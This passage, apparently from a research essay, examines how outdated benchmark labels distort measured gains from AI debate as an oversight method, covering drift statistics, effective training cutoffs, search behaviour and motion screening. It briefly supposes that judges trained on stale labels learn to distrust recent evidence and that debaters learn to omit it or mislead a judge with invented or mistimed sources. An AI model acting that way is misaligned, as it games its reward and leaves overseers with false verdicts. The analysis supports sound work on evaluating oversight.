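because each verdict that the debate corrects on an outdated motion counts as a new error. The measured gain reaches zero when *e* = *g*/(*g* + *c*). If the judge is equally accurate on all motions, *c* equals *g* and this happens only at *e* = ½. With *g* = 10 and *c* = 50, it happens at one sixth.

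Under the formula for one-way changes in the previous section, one sixth of the labels in a set of motions will be outdated after about nine years if the correct answers change at a rate of 0.02 a year, and after less than two years if the rate is 0.1.

Outdated labels can also exaggerate a gain. This can happen when the judge is the newer model and the debaters rely on an old collection of documents. If the judge gives the current answer on 70% of outdated motions when alone but only 40% after a debate, *c* is −30. With *g* = 10 and *e* = 10%, the measured gain is 12 points and the actual gain is only 6. A measured gain is therefore not a safe lower bound on the actual gain, because label errors can exaggerate an effect as well as hide it.

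### Why better debaters can look worse

Two hypothetical teams use the same judge and the same 100 motions, ten of which have outdated labels. The first team's debaters know of nothing after the label date. They bring the judge to 75% accuracy on the motions with current labels and leave its verdicts on the other ten unchanged, so it still gives the old answer to seven of them. The second team's debaters search the web and bring the judge to 80% true accuracy on both groups of motions.

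The first team measures a judge accuracy of 74.5% and the second 74%, but the judge was actually right 70.5% of the time with the first team's debaters and 80% with the second's. A reader who saw only the published scores would conclude that web access adds nothing.

The problem grows as debaters improve, because a stronger debater finds more of the answers that have changed and persuades the judge of more of them. A judge who gives the currently correct answer every time scores only 1 − *e*, where *e* is the share of labels that are outdated, while a judge who always gives the answer that was correct on the label date scores 100%.

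In experiments that assign sides, the label also determines which debater counts as honest. If the label is outdated, the experimenters record the debater arguing for the current answer as dishonest. If that debater wins, they count the result as a win for lying, even though the judge chose the correct answer. Enough such motions would make the proposal's main assumption, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, look weaker than it is.

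Jeong and colleagues compared different combinations of tools, which gives a rough check on the size of the effect in their tests. On FEVER, two debaters without any tools scored 62.0%. The score was 60.5% when one of them could search the web and 65.5% when one could use the Wikipedia collection instead. Outdated labels could produce this pattern if the collection's articles were closer in age to the labels than the live web was.

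Two debaters who both searched the web scored 67.0%, while two who both used Wikipedia scored 67.5%. The results on the other three collections were just as close. With 200 claims, the margin of error is about six points either way, so if outdated labels affected these comparisons, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

### When the label is a training reward

An outdated label can make a test score misleading, and if it is used in training, it can change how a model behaves. The direction of that change follows from the arithmetic above, but finding its size requires experiments.

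In the original proposal for debate, the debaters earn their reward by winning over the judge, so labels play no direct part. Labels matter when developers train the judge to match known answers. Suppose the judge receives one point for each verdict that matches the label. If a fraction *e* of the labels were outdated, and these were scattered at random, a judge with a true accuracy of *a* would have an expected reward per motion of *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*. This rises with *a* as long as *e* is below one half, so the outdated labels would weaken the incentive to find the truth by the factor 1 − 2*e* but would not reverse it.

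In practice, though, related labels tend to expire together. In a training set of 1,000 motions, for example, 90 might name members of a government that has since lost power. Only 9% of the set is outdated, but every label in that group is wrong. A model that can recognize these motions gets the most reward by answering as if the old government were still in power. More generally, a model gets more reward for the old answer in any group of motions it can recognize where more than half the labels have expired.

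On all 90 motions, the losing argument cites a recent event against an older consensus, so a judge could learn to distrust recent evidence in general, including on other motions. Debaters trained to persuade that judge would then have a reason to leave such evidence out. If the developers instead reward debaters directly for reaching the labelled answer, a debater with a search tool loses reward for reporting that the police chief has died.

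Outdated labels also cause a problem when rewards are based on probabilities. Under a logarithmic score like the one in the experiments on science-fiction stories, a judge does best by reporting the probability that the label is "true" rather than the probability that the motion is true. Suppose a judge has the correct current answers to a group of motions, but 10% of the labels are outdated. Ignoring the small penalty per round, the judge scores −0.68 on average if it puts 99% on the current answer every time, and −0.47 if it puts 90% on it. Training would therefore teach a well-informed judge to express less confidence than it should.

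Testing on held-out motions from the same set does not reveal any of this, since their labels are equally old. One warning sign is a score higher than a judge who always finds the truth would get. If a tenth of the labels are outdated, that judge scores 90%, so a judge who scores 95% must have agreed with at least half of the outdated labels. A developer who does not know what share of the labels is outdated would probably take the higher score for progress.

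### How many labels are outdated in existing benchmarks

These formulas require an estimate of *e*. Jiang and colleagues, whose example of an outdated population answer appears in the first section, measured how outdated five popular question sets were by July 2025. They published the results as a short conference paper in March 2026.

A language model, Qwen2.5-14B, first picked out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a checkable answer that can change. It judged each question three times, and the majority judgement was used. Three annotators checked 150 of these judgements and found that the model had missed no time-sensitive questions. Its accuracy was 90%, which together with the reported F1 score implies that about one in six of the questions it picked out were not time-sensitive.

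The researchers then searched for the current answer to each question on 18 and 19 July 2025. They first looked for a Wikipedia page and had GPT-4o-mini extract the answer. Only 22.3% of the questions had a suitable page. For the others, a program split the question into smaller ones and searched Google up to 15 times, stopping when Qwen2.5-14B rated the evidence sufficient.

Finally, a language model compared answers in pairs and decided whether they stated the same fact. Three pairs matter for each question: the label and the current answer, the tested model's answer and the label, and the tested model's answer and the current one. Jiang and colleagues computed three measures from them, all over time-sensitive questions only:

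- The Dataset Drift Score is the share of questions on which the label differs from the current answer.
- The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share on which the tested model gives the current answer but the label marks it wrong.
- The Temporal Alignment Gap is the share of the model's answers that match the current answer minus the share that match the label. A positive gap means the model agrees more often with current facts than with the benchmark.

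The researchers tested eight models released between July 2023 and September 2024: four Llama models, two Qwen models, Ministral-8B and GPT-4o-mini. These models are now old, and the researchers note that they did not test larger models or reasoning models.

| Question set | Year | Questions | Time-sensitive | Reported drift among time-sensitive questions | Drift as a share of all questions | Misleading rate for GPT-4o-mini |
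|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 11,313 | 2.22% | 37.05% | 0.8% | 19.92% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 3,270 | 13.76% | 63.78% | 8.8% | 17.11% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 7,830 | 10.19% | 24.19% | 2.5% | 24.06% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 817 | 19.58% | 36.88% | 7.2% | 23.13% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 2,475 | 11.15% | 28.26% | 3.2% | 22.10% |

The misleading rate ranged from 7.6% to 24.1% across all models and question sets. GPT-4o-mini gave the most current answers on every set and had the highest misleading rate on four of the five. Release dates explain little here, although Jiang and colleagues conclude that outdated labels penalize newer models more. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-14B both came out in September 2024, but their rates on Natural Questions were 9.5% and 16.0%. Models that gave more current answers generally lost more points, as one would expect from the arithmetic.

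The Temporal Alignment Gap was positive in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set. On BoolQ, however, all four Llama models agreed more often with the old labels than with the current answers.

#### Shares of what?

The figures of 24% to 64% are shares of the time-sensitive questions only. An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Jiang and colleagues multiplied them by the share of questions that are time-sensitive and found that drift affected less than 3.2% of all questions in three of the five sets. The researchers replied that this understates the problem, because models still regularly lose points for correct answers to time-sensitive questions.

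The reviewer's calculation is right for a score on the whole benchmark. GPT-4o-mini's misleading rate of 23.13% on TruthfulQA amounts to 37 of 817 questions, which lowers its overall score by about 4.5 points. On TriviaQA the drop is less than half a point. The reply's figure is right for anyone who selects motions about current affairs, since almost all of them may be time-sensitive.

#### Are the drift figures right?

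The figure of 63.78% for BoolQ is hard to believe. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, so the answers to almost two thirds of the time-sensitive ones would have had to switch between yes and no in about six years. The paper's other figures rule this out if the answers were compared consistently.

GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.78% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. This includes 17.11% where its answer didn't match the label and 60.67% where it did. The label must be current for that 60.67%, so it can differ from the current answer on at most 39.33% of the questions.

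If every answer was a plain yes or no, the drift can be calculated exactly. When the label and the current answer differ, the model's answer must match one of them. The share that matches only the current answer is the misleading rate, and the share that matches only the label is the misleading rate minus the Temporal Alignment Gap. Adding the two gives a drift of 29.8% from GPT-4o-mini's results. The other seven models' results give between 26% and 29%, so the separate estimates agree closely.

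The Natural Questions figure is wrong in the opposite direction, since the reported drift of 24.19% is too low. GPT-4o-mini matched either the label or the current answer, but not both, on 35.1% of the time-sensitive questions. The two answers must differ on all of these, so drift must be at least 35.1%. TriviaQA and TruthfulQA pass the same check, and SelfAware fails it by about one percentage point.

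Errors in matching could explain a small discrepancy. According to the appendix, the comparing model received the question and two answers, and was told to reply "True" if they stated the same fact and "False" otherwise. Its instructions allowed for synonyms, abbreviations and different date formats, but did not cover comparing a one-word label with a paragraph. This matters for BoolQ because the search program could return long answers with explanations and doubts. Still, human annotators found the comparisons 97% accurate, so matching errors are unlikely to explain a gap of at least 24 points on BoolQ or 11 on Natural Questions.

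A copying error seems more likely. The drift scores for BoolQ (63.78%) and Natural Questions (24.19%) are identical to the shares of current answers that the paper reports for Qwen2.5-14B on those two sets. These are also the two scores that clearly fail the consistency check. The other three drift scores do not match that model's results. The paper offers no explanation.

The current answers also contain errors. Annotators found 89.5% of 105 sampled answers accurate. On a yes-or-no question, a wrong search result turns agreement into disagreement or the reverse, so the formula for outdated labels applies again. If the search was wrong 10.5% of the time on BoolQ, an observed drift of 28% corresponds to a true drift of about 22%.

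Other errors work in the opposite direction. The instructions for deciding whether a search had found enough evidence allowed data that was "not the most recent". They excluded old information only if it was more than a decade out of date and not identified as such. Some recent changes may therefore have gone unnoticed.

Drift also includes labels that were wrong from the start. In their reply to the reviewer, Jiang and colleagues cite the BoolQ question of whether one has to pay to use the ITV Hub, a British streaming service. The label is "true", and they call it outdated because viewers can now watch free with advertisements. But the accompanying passage describes an optional ad-free subscription, which suggests the basic service was already free then. A motion writer should remove such a label either way, but it isn't evidence of how fast facts change.

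#### The effect of old passages

BoolQ supplies a short passage with each question, and Jiang and colleagues tested eight models with and without it. With the passage, GPT-4o-mini's Temporal Alignment Gap fell from +4.4 points to −14.9, and Ministral-8B's fell from +4.9 to −15.8. The gap fell for seven models and barely changed for Llama-2-7B. The researchers conclude that outdated passages cause models to revert to obsolete answers.

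This is plausible, and it would matter when debaters quote from a fixed collection of documents. But the test cannot separate the effect of old passages from that of bad search results. BoolQ takes its answers from the passages, so a model that reads the passage will agree with the label more often even if the label is still correct and the search result is wrong. A cleaner test would use only questions for which a person has confirmed that the answer changed.

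#### From drift to *e*

For a set of yes-or-no questions, *e* is the share of questions that are time-sensitive multiplied by the drift among them. BoolQ's *e* is 8.8% with the reported drift and about 4% with a drift of 26% to 30%.

Open questions must first be turned into motions. Suppose a team makes one motion from each TruthfulQA question and its recorded answer, such as "The most populous country is China", and labels them all true. Then *e* is 19.58% × 36.88%, or 7.2%. If the judge is equally accurate on all motions, an actual gain of 10 points is measured as 8.6. If the judge gives the old answers when there is no debate, as in the earlier example, an actual gain of 12.9 points is measured as 5.7.

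A set of only true motions would be easy to game, so the team would probably write false ones as well. Most of these keep their label when the answer changes, as "The most populous country is Brazil" did in 2023. A false motion becomes outdated only if it names the new answer. If half the motions are false and few of them name a new answer, *e* falls to about 3.6%, and the measured gains in the two cases are 9.3 and 7.8 points.

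The choice of questions can matter much more than the choice of benchmark. If the team used only the 160 time-sensitive questions in TruthfulQA, again labelling every motion true, *e* would be 36.9%. The 10-point gain would shrink to 2.6 points in the equal case. With a judge who remembers the old answers, debate would appear to lower accuracy by 12 points.

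## How debaters and judges handle facts that changed after training

Suppose the second team in the India example rechecks its labels before the run and changes this one to "true". The scoring is now right, but the judge's training data still ends before India passed China, while the debaters' ends after. Whether the judge reaches the correct answer depends on what each model learned in training and what the debaters can look up.

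In the table below, one debater defends the current answer, the other defends the old one, and only the debaters can search the web.

| Debaters remember | Judge remembers | Advantage without search | Advantage with search | What a correct verdict shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old answer | Old answer | Old answer, strongly | Current answer, if its debater finds the change | Without search, little beyond luck; with search, that evidence overcame the judge's memory |
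| Old answer | New answer | Current answer, because the judge knows it | Current answer | Mainly what the judge already knew |
| New answer | Old answer | Uncertain, because the judge cannot check the news | Current answer | That the debate informed the judge |
| New answer | New answer | Current answer | Current answer | Little, because the judge needed no debate |

If both debaters and the judge learned only the old answer in training and none can search, the debater on the correct side has to invent its evidence. A wrong verdict then results from the missing information, so it doesn't show whether lying is easier than refuting a lie.

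In the example, the debaters know more than the judge, but without search results even a careful judge has good reason to keep the old answer. The experimenters assign the sides, so one debater will claim that the fact has changed whether it has or not, and the claim alone is no evidence. Suppose the judge's training data ended five years ago and facts of this kind change at a rate of 0.02 a year. The chance that this one has changed is then about 9.5%. To raise it above 50%, the debater has to offer evidence that is more than about 9.5 times as likely to appear if the fact changed as if it did not. A model can make up a UN announcement, complete with a date and a ten-digit figure, so an unsupported description of one may not be strong enough, but a quotation that software has checked against the source easily can be.

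### Stated and effective cutoffs

The developer's stated training cutoff is a poor guide to which row of the table applies. *Dated Data* (2024) distinguishes this reported cutoff from the effective cutoff, the date up to which a model's knowledge of a particular resource extends. For example, a model with a reported cutoff of 2023 might know the tax code only as it stood in 2022. The two dates differed drastically for a variety of models, particularly newer ones.

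*Dated Data* traces the differences to two problems with training data. Each release of CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, contains material older than the release date suggests. Developers also try to remove repeated text but miss some of it, so old versions of a page can remain alongside the new one.

Even with perfect data handling, most text about a recently changed fact would predate the change. By December 2023, India had been the most populous country for about eight months. If writers had mentioned the most populous country at a constant rate over the previous ten years, about 93% of those mentions would have named China. The real share was probably lower because the change made news, but many changes get far less coverage.

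Researchers can also estimate a model's effective cutoff from outside, by asking it about dated events. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) selected 1,713 questions about unpredictable events reported between 2021 and 2025, roughly seven a week. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the recorded answer, and its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators. An algorithm then looked for dates at which a tested model's average score fell abruptly.

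| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Cutoff stated by the model | Dates of detected drops | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
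| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | December 2023 | December 2023 | March 2023 | 81% |

The three dates agree for GPT-4o but differ by almost three years for GPT-OSS-120B. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the judges that Carro and colleagues used, has a stated cutoff eight months after India passed China in population, but its accuracy dropped a month before the change. Its training data may still include the UN's forecast of the change, so the only way to find out what it would answer is to ask it directly.

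Some models lose accuracy in stages. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then to December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs reflect separate phases of training. However, the scores of at least eleven models from nine developers drop in the second half of February 2023. A shared cause, such as a common source of web text or harder questions after that date, seems more likely than so many developers having matching training schedules. Harder questions cannot fully explain the drop, because Grok-4's score does not fall at that point.

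The refusal rates matter for debate because a debater has to argue its side. A model that would normally reply "I don't know" must still make a case, and readers of the transcript may not be able to tell that the model had no information about the subject.

### Recalling what was true at a given date

*Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (Herel, Mikolov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could match more than 8,000 news events from 2018 to 2024 to their dates. Its method, TimeShift, puts a date before a headline, as in "It is April 13, 2022", and calculates the probability the model assigns to the whole text. The year with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. If the year is right, the method repeats the test for the month and then the day.

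The best model, Gemma-2 27B, chose the right year for 55.2% of events and the exact day for 2.1%. Picking one of the seven years at random would give 14.3%. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and so is needed for debating, its accuracy for the year fell to 44.1%. Across all models, accuracy was lower for events closer to the training cutoff.

Rewording the headlines also changed many answers. Herel's team reports a "stability" of 39.4% for Gemma-2 27B, defined as the chance that it dates a paraphrase to the right year if it dated the original correctly. That definition does not fit the results well, because the least stable model scored 11.1%, which is worse than random choice. The figures make more sense as the share of all events that a model dated correctly in both wordings. By that measure, Gemma-2 27B kept about 71% of its correct answers. Under either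 reading, a single question is an unreliable test of what a model knows.

These models are now old, and not every model declines steadily towards its cutoff. In the later tests by Pęzik and colleagues, Grok-4 averaged 1.67 out of 2 from 2021 until its first drop in late 2024.

*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on who held a position or which team an athlete played for on a given day, such as who ran Apple on 1 January 1998. GPT-4o did best, with 72.0% correct, or 75.8% when the question gave the whole period instead of one day. Average scores across models were about 80% for heads of state, 56% for companies, 43% for athletes and 26% for organizations. A judge is therefore much more likely to know who was president in a given year than who ran a particular institution.

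The researchers also gave the models accurate text about the wrong period, as a debater might. In one test, the question was about the past and the text described the present, and the other test reversed the periods.

| Model | Past question, no text | Past question, later text | Present question, no text | Present question, older text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.0% | 57.3% | 70.5% | 61.8% |
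| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.3% | 61.2% | 68.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.5% | 26.6% | 54.7% | 38.8% |
| Phi-4 | 47.8% | 10.0% | 51.0% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.4% | 10.8% | 53.1% | 42.1% |

Later text lowered accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points, and older text by about 10. If a motion states a past date, a debater can quote today's facts accurately and still lead the judge to the wrong answer. Old articles do less harm on motions about the present, but the loss is large enough to hide a modest gain from debate.

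Dates within the text helped the models notice the mismatch. When Zhu and colleagues removed them from the later text, GPT-4o took its answer from that text 39.6% of the time, up from 14.6%. Experimenters should therefore keep publication dates attached to any passage a debater quotes.

### Searching only when the question asks for it

A model with access to a search tool may not check whether a fact has changed. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BLINDTOCHANGE*, tested this with 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026, all after the training cutoffs of the eight models they studied. For each event they wrote a direct question and an indirect request. For the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died on 5 March 2026, the direct question is whether he is alive, and the indirect request is for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword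 for a book about programming languages. A model fails the indirect test if it recommends him.

The researchers kept a request only if the model recommended the person in all three attempts without search. If the model then omits the person after searching, that is good evidence that it found the change. The filter also limits the results to cases where the old answer is prominent in the model's memory, so failure rates for requests in general may be lower.

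With the developers' search tools, median accuracy on deaths was 27.5 points lower for indirect requests than for direct questions, even at high reasoning effort. At low effort, the difference was 40.5 points. For departures from office, the difference was 15.0 points at high effort and 18.7 at low effort. The models were probably more inclined to check officeholders because people change jobs routinely.

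In a second setup, all models used the same search tool. The prompt included the date, the model's training cutoff, and an instruction to search before answering questions that might be time-sensitive. The median difference for deaths was still 21.8 points at high effort and 42.5 at low effort.

Most failures occurred because the model didn't search for the relevant fact. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort in this setup, at least 75% of the failures on deaths involved no search that could have revealed the death. Claude Opus 4.7 made no searches for 68% of these requests at low effort, but it was right 79% of the time when it made two or more. More reasoning helped mainly because it led models to search. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the indirect requests about deaths rose from 35.5% at low effort to 94.5% at high effort.

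Most factual motions resemble the direct questions because they name the fact at issue. A debater assigned to argue that India is the most populous country can easily tell what to search for. At high effort, nearly all the configurations answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly. Low effort was less reliable. For example, Qwen3.7-Max with its developer's own search tool answered only 21% correctly at low effort, compared with 100% at high effort.

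Other motions depend on a changed fact that they do not mention. One example is "The world's most populous country has completed a census since 2015." This became true when China finished its 2020 census and false when India, whose last completed census was in 2011, overtook China in population. A debater who assumes that the country is China can find official results from its latest census and argue confidently for the wrong answer. If the opponent makes the same assumption, nobody in the debate will mention India. The experiments by Phukan and colleagues did not include debates, so it is unknown how often an opponent would catch this mistake.

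### A probe for claims about later events

A model may still be able to assess claims about events that happened after its training cutoff. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, needed false claims that GPT-4o-mini could not check from memory. They used a two-stage probe to find suitable claims about events after October 2023, when the model's training data ends.

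In the first stage, the researchers asked the model when each of 20 events took place, whether it had reliable knowledge of the event, what specific facts it could recall and how confident it was on a scale from 1 to 5. The model reported reliable knowledge of 12 events, often because they concerned an old topic, such as climate change. The researchers kept the other eight, including the Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore.

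The second stage covered 800 false claims that another model had written about those eight events. For each claim, GPT-4o-mini had to answer "true", "false" or "uncertain" and state the basis for its answer.

| Reported basis | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable basis | 398 | 49.8% |
| General knowledge of the topic | 370 | 46.3% |
| Resemblance to a known conspiracy theory | 31 | 3.9% |
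| Recall of specific facts | 1 | 0.1% |

General knowledge was often enough for the model because some claims, such as that the World Economic Forum implants microchips in people, are implausible whatever happened at the event. Only 17% of the claims about the forum's 2024 meeting had no reported basis, compared with 55–63% for the Olympics, the bridge, Iran's missile attack on Israel and Project 2025, a conservative plan for the US government.

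These categories come from the model's own reports, but they did predict how well it later judged the claims. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini imitated survey respondents and rated how believable the claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. It rated true claims only 0.28 points higher than false claims for which it had reported no basis, but 1.27 points higher than false claims for which it had reported general knowledge. This only modestly supports the probe, because a model that can explain why a claim is false will naturally rate it lower.

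A "no basis" response also does not show that a claim concerns something after the training cutoff. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a stated cutoff of January 2025, later than most of the events, but it returned "no basis" for 105 of the 240 false claims in the main experiment, and GPT-4o-mini did so for 108. The claims were invented and had never circulated, so a model's training data could cover an event without containing the claim. Guo and colleagues applied the second stage only to false claims, but anyone building a motion set also needs to know which true claims a model can support.

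Instructions can also affect how a judge without relevant facts rates claims. When the researchers described common persuasion strategies to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims with no basis stayed at 4.38. Adding a reminder that persuasive language does not make a claim false removed this effect and improved its judgement overall. Two teams using the same judge and motions could therefore measure different accuracy if their prompts give different instructions about rhetoric.

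### Questioning the models before the debate

The practical response is to test each model on the facts relevant to each motion, then give the debaters the same means of finding out more. This takes four steps, and none is enough alone.

Before the debate, researchers should ask the judge and both debaters about the motion in separate conversations without search. They should allow "true", "false" and "don't know", and ask what the answer is based on. They should also use several wordings, including a negated one, because a model may change its answer when the wording changes. The judge's answers also serve as the baseline for the debate gain.

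A model that guesses at random will answer all three wordings correctly one time in eight. A model can also answer consistently by making a plausible inference without knowing about the event, and it may answer "don't know" because it was trained to refuse questions about recent events. This step also can't establish the correct answer. If all the models contradict the label, the label needs checking, but the models may share the same outdated data.

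If experimenters record the judge's answer and confidence before the debate, they can report results separately for motions on which the judge began with the old answer, the current answer or no answer. A debate that corrects a confident mistake has achieved more than one that confirms what the judge already knew. However, confidence ratings are only a rough guide. GPT-4o-mini's average confidence was 2.31 out of 5 on claims for which it reported no basis, although it could have chosen 1. Grok-4 was wrong about its own training cutoff by about a year, which is another reason not to rely on what a model reports about its knowledge.

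Every prompt should state the run date, because a model may otherwise assume that the present is the last period its training data covers. From the date, the model can infer that time has passed, but not what has changed. Some models ignore even an obvious sign that they can't know the answer. When Zhu and colleagues asked who would hold a position in 2050, GPT-4o correctly answered "Unknown" 99% of the time and Llama-3-8B only 2%. Knowing the date might also make a judge more willing to accept invented news, since it has more reason to expect changes it hasn't heard of.

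Both debaters should have the same search tool, search limit and reasoning effort. Otherwise the side with better access can win because it found the news, whatever the merits of its case. Even with equal access, some models search more readily than others. Using two copies of one model reduces that problem, but both may share the same outdated assumption and fail to check it. The debater defending the old answer can also find plenty of real articles to support it.

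Search also makes the results harder to interpret, because a judge might learn the current answer from the retrieved passages without using the arguments. Experimenters can test this by giving the judge the same passages, with their publication dates, but no debate. If the judge does equally well, the gain came from the search.

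## Screening candidate motions for answers that may change

A team can avoid many of these problems by removing motions with unstable answers before running any debates. Rahman and colleagues did this for claims about COVID-19 and published the prompt they used, so readers can check which claims passed the screening.

### A filter for COVID-19 claims

The study tested whether debate helps people judge claims on which they already hold strong views. The researchers surveyed 650 people and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each judge marked a claim true or false, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and then answered again. The final data cover 448 sessions of each type. Accuracy rose by 6.9 points with debate and fell slightly with consultancy.

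The claims came from *Check-COVID* (2023), a collection of 1,504 claims that annotators took from news articles or wrote themselves and then compared with journal abstracts. The abstracts supported 505 claims, refuted 504 and did not settle the other 495. Rahman and colleagues needed claims that were either true or false, so they probably started with the 1,009 that had a definite label. They ended up with 121, about 12% of those.

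GPT-4o did the first round of screening. A claim had to meet all six of these criteria:

1. A non-expert would find the wrong answer plausible.
2. People's existing beliefs could affect their first judgement.
3. Reliable sources can settle the claim.
4. The style of the claim does not give away the answer.
5. The claim is realistic and resembles those that fact-checkers face.
6. The claim does not depend on an unstated time or context.

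The researchers then went through the remaining claims by hand.

The sixth criterion rules out case counts from specific periods, facts that held in 2019 or 2020 but may no longer hold, missing dates, unclear references such as "they", and terms too broad to verify. Case counts do not belong in this list, because a claim about the number of cases in April 2020 is a dated motion and has a more stable answer than a present-tense claim about how the virus spreads.

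The criterion doesn't cover the possibility that a new study will overturn a claim. GPT-4o would also have had trouble recognizing recent changes, since its stated training cutoff is October 2023.

An outdated label could have affected the debates as well as the scoring. The researchers gave the debaters web pages to cite, with factual sources for the answer labeled correct and misinformation for the one labeled incorrect. They often had to search unreliable sites to find the misinformation. If a label was outdated, the debater defending the current answer would have had mostly unreliable pages to cite.

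### Which claims could still change?

Rahman and colleagues list ten of their claims without the labels. The table sorts these claims by how easily new evidence could change the answer, based only on their wording.

| Claim (shortened) | What could change the answer | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Molnupiravir produced promising results in early studies in cells and animals | A retraction or reanalysis of those studies | Low |
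| Hydroxychloroquine is consistently effective in hospital patients | Very little, once a sound trial has found no benefit | Low |
| Talking can propel droplets that stay in the air for 8 to 14 minutes | Failure to reproduce the measurement | Low |
| People who don't feel ill may carry as much virus as those with symptoms | Errors in the original measurements | Low |
| Homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks | Better fabrics or better tests | Low |
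| Flight allowed bats to evolve protection against viruses | Support for another explanation | High |
| Pregnant women are at increased risk of severe illness | Vaccination, new variants, larger studies | High |
| Men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure | Vaccination, repeat infections, larger studies | High |
| Stealth transmissions play only a minor role in the spread | New variants, better estimates | High |
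| COVID-19 has no niche that depends on humidity or temperature | More years of seasonal data | High |

The molnupiravir claim is about studies that have already finished, so it would still be true if a later trial found that the drug did not help patients. A debater could use such a trial to mislead the judge, but that would not make the label outdated. The claim's weakness is the word "promising", because two labellers could disagree about what counts as promising no matter when they labelled the claim.

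The claim about stealth transmissions passed both GPT-4o's screening and the manual check, but it should have failed the sixth criterion. "Stealth" could refer to people who never develop symptoms or to those who have not developed them yet, and "minor" has no threshold. The claim also doesn't specify a time period, even though the share of such transmissions can vary with the variant and people's immunity.

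Words such as "can" and "consistently" make some of the other claims more stable. One sound experiment is enough to establish that something can happen, and later failures to observe it do not refute the claim. One sound trial without a benefit refutes "consistently effective", whatever later trials find.

The main result of the study probably holds. The ten claims are not a random sample, but suppose that half of the 121 are exposed to new evidence, that the evidence behind their labels was four years old at the time of the debates, and that answers change at a rate of 0.015 a year, as conclusions about liver disease do. Three or four labels would then be outdated. If judges were equally accurate on all claims, the measured gain of 6.9 points would correspond to an actual gain of 7.3. Conclusions about a new disease probably change faster, but even at three times the rate, about ten labels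 would be outdated and the actual gain would be 8.3 points. The actual gain could be smaller than measured if the choice of sources led judges towards the old answers.

### A classifier for stable questions

Screening by hand is slow, so Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, trained a small model to recognize questions whose answers stay the same. They collected factual questions that people had put to an AI chat assistant, and linguists labelled each one "evergreen" or "mutable". They added 1,449 questions that GPT-4.1 generated and the linguists checked. The full set has 4,757 questions, with 3,487 for training and 1,270 for testing. GPT-4.1 translated them from Russian into English, and from English into French, German, Hebrew, Arabic and Chinese.

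The classifier, EG-E5, had an average weighted F1 score of 0.906 across the seven languages. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.875, GPT-4.1 scored 0.807, and random guessing would score 0.637. For each class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions assigned to the class that belong there) and recall (the share of the class's questions that the model finds). The weighted score averages the two classes' F1 scores, weighted by the number of questions in each. A motion writer would need the recall for mutable questions, and a weighted F1 score of 0.906 does not mean that the classifier catches 90.6% of them.

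EG-E5 misclassified stable questions as mutable twice as often as the reverse. For screening, this is the better kind of error, because the team loses a usable motion rather than keeping a bad one. Superlatives often caused errors in both directions. The classifier labeled "What is the most popular social network in the world?" as evergreen, and "India is the world's most populous country" is a similar claim.

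The classifier also classifies questions, and turning a question into a motion can change how stable the answer is. The answer to "How many people live in India?" changes every day, but "India has more than one billion inhabitants" has been true for over two decades and will probably stay true for many more. A team that screened the question with EG-E5 would discard a good motion.

Different filters can also give different estimates of how much of a question set is unstable. EG-E5 classed 18% of Natural Questions and 6% of TriviaQA as mutable. The language model used in *When Benchmarks Age* classed 10.19% and 2.22% of the same sets as time-sensitive. The studies used different definitions and may not have examined the same questions, so both pairs of figures may be correct.

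### Is a fact settled after 20 or 30 years?

The linguists usually treated a fact as established if it had not changed for 20 to 30 years. Pletenev and colleagues add that this depends on the field, citing astronomy as an exception because the record for the largest known star changed recently.

The rule would have correctly excluded the advice to keep peanuts from high-risk infants, which lasted less than eight years. But it would have accepted "Pluto is a planet" from the 1950s until 2006, and it would have accepted "Human cells normally contain 48 chromosomes". Theophilus Painter reported that number in 1923, and biologists believed it until 1956, when Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan published the correct count of 46. The error lasted that long because the methods for separating chromosomes were poor.

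In other cases the rule is too strict. Physicists first detected gravitational waves directly in 2015 and have detected them many times since, but under the rule their existence would not count as settled until at least 2035. A newly proved theorem would also not count as settled for at least 20 years, even if a computer had checked the proof.

The rule removes nearly all claims that change quickly, as the arithmetic from the section on rates shows. Suppose half the claims in a field change at a rate of 0.2 a year and the other half at 0.015. After 25 years, 0.7% of the fast-changing claims and 69% of the slow-changing ones are unchanged, so about 99% of the survivors are slow-changing. However, at a constant rate a slow-changing claim is no safer in its twenty-sixth year than in its first, and 14% of the survivors will change within the next ten years.

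A claim's age is better evidence that it will last if researchers have kept testing it. A motion writer should therefore ask both how long people have believed the claim and when somebody last had a good chance of proving it wrong.

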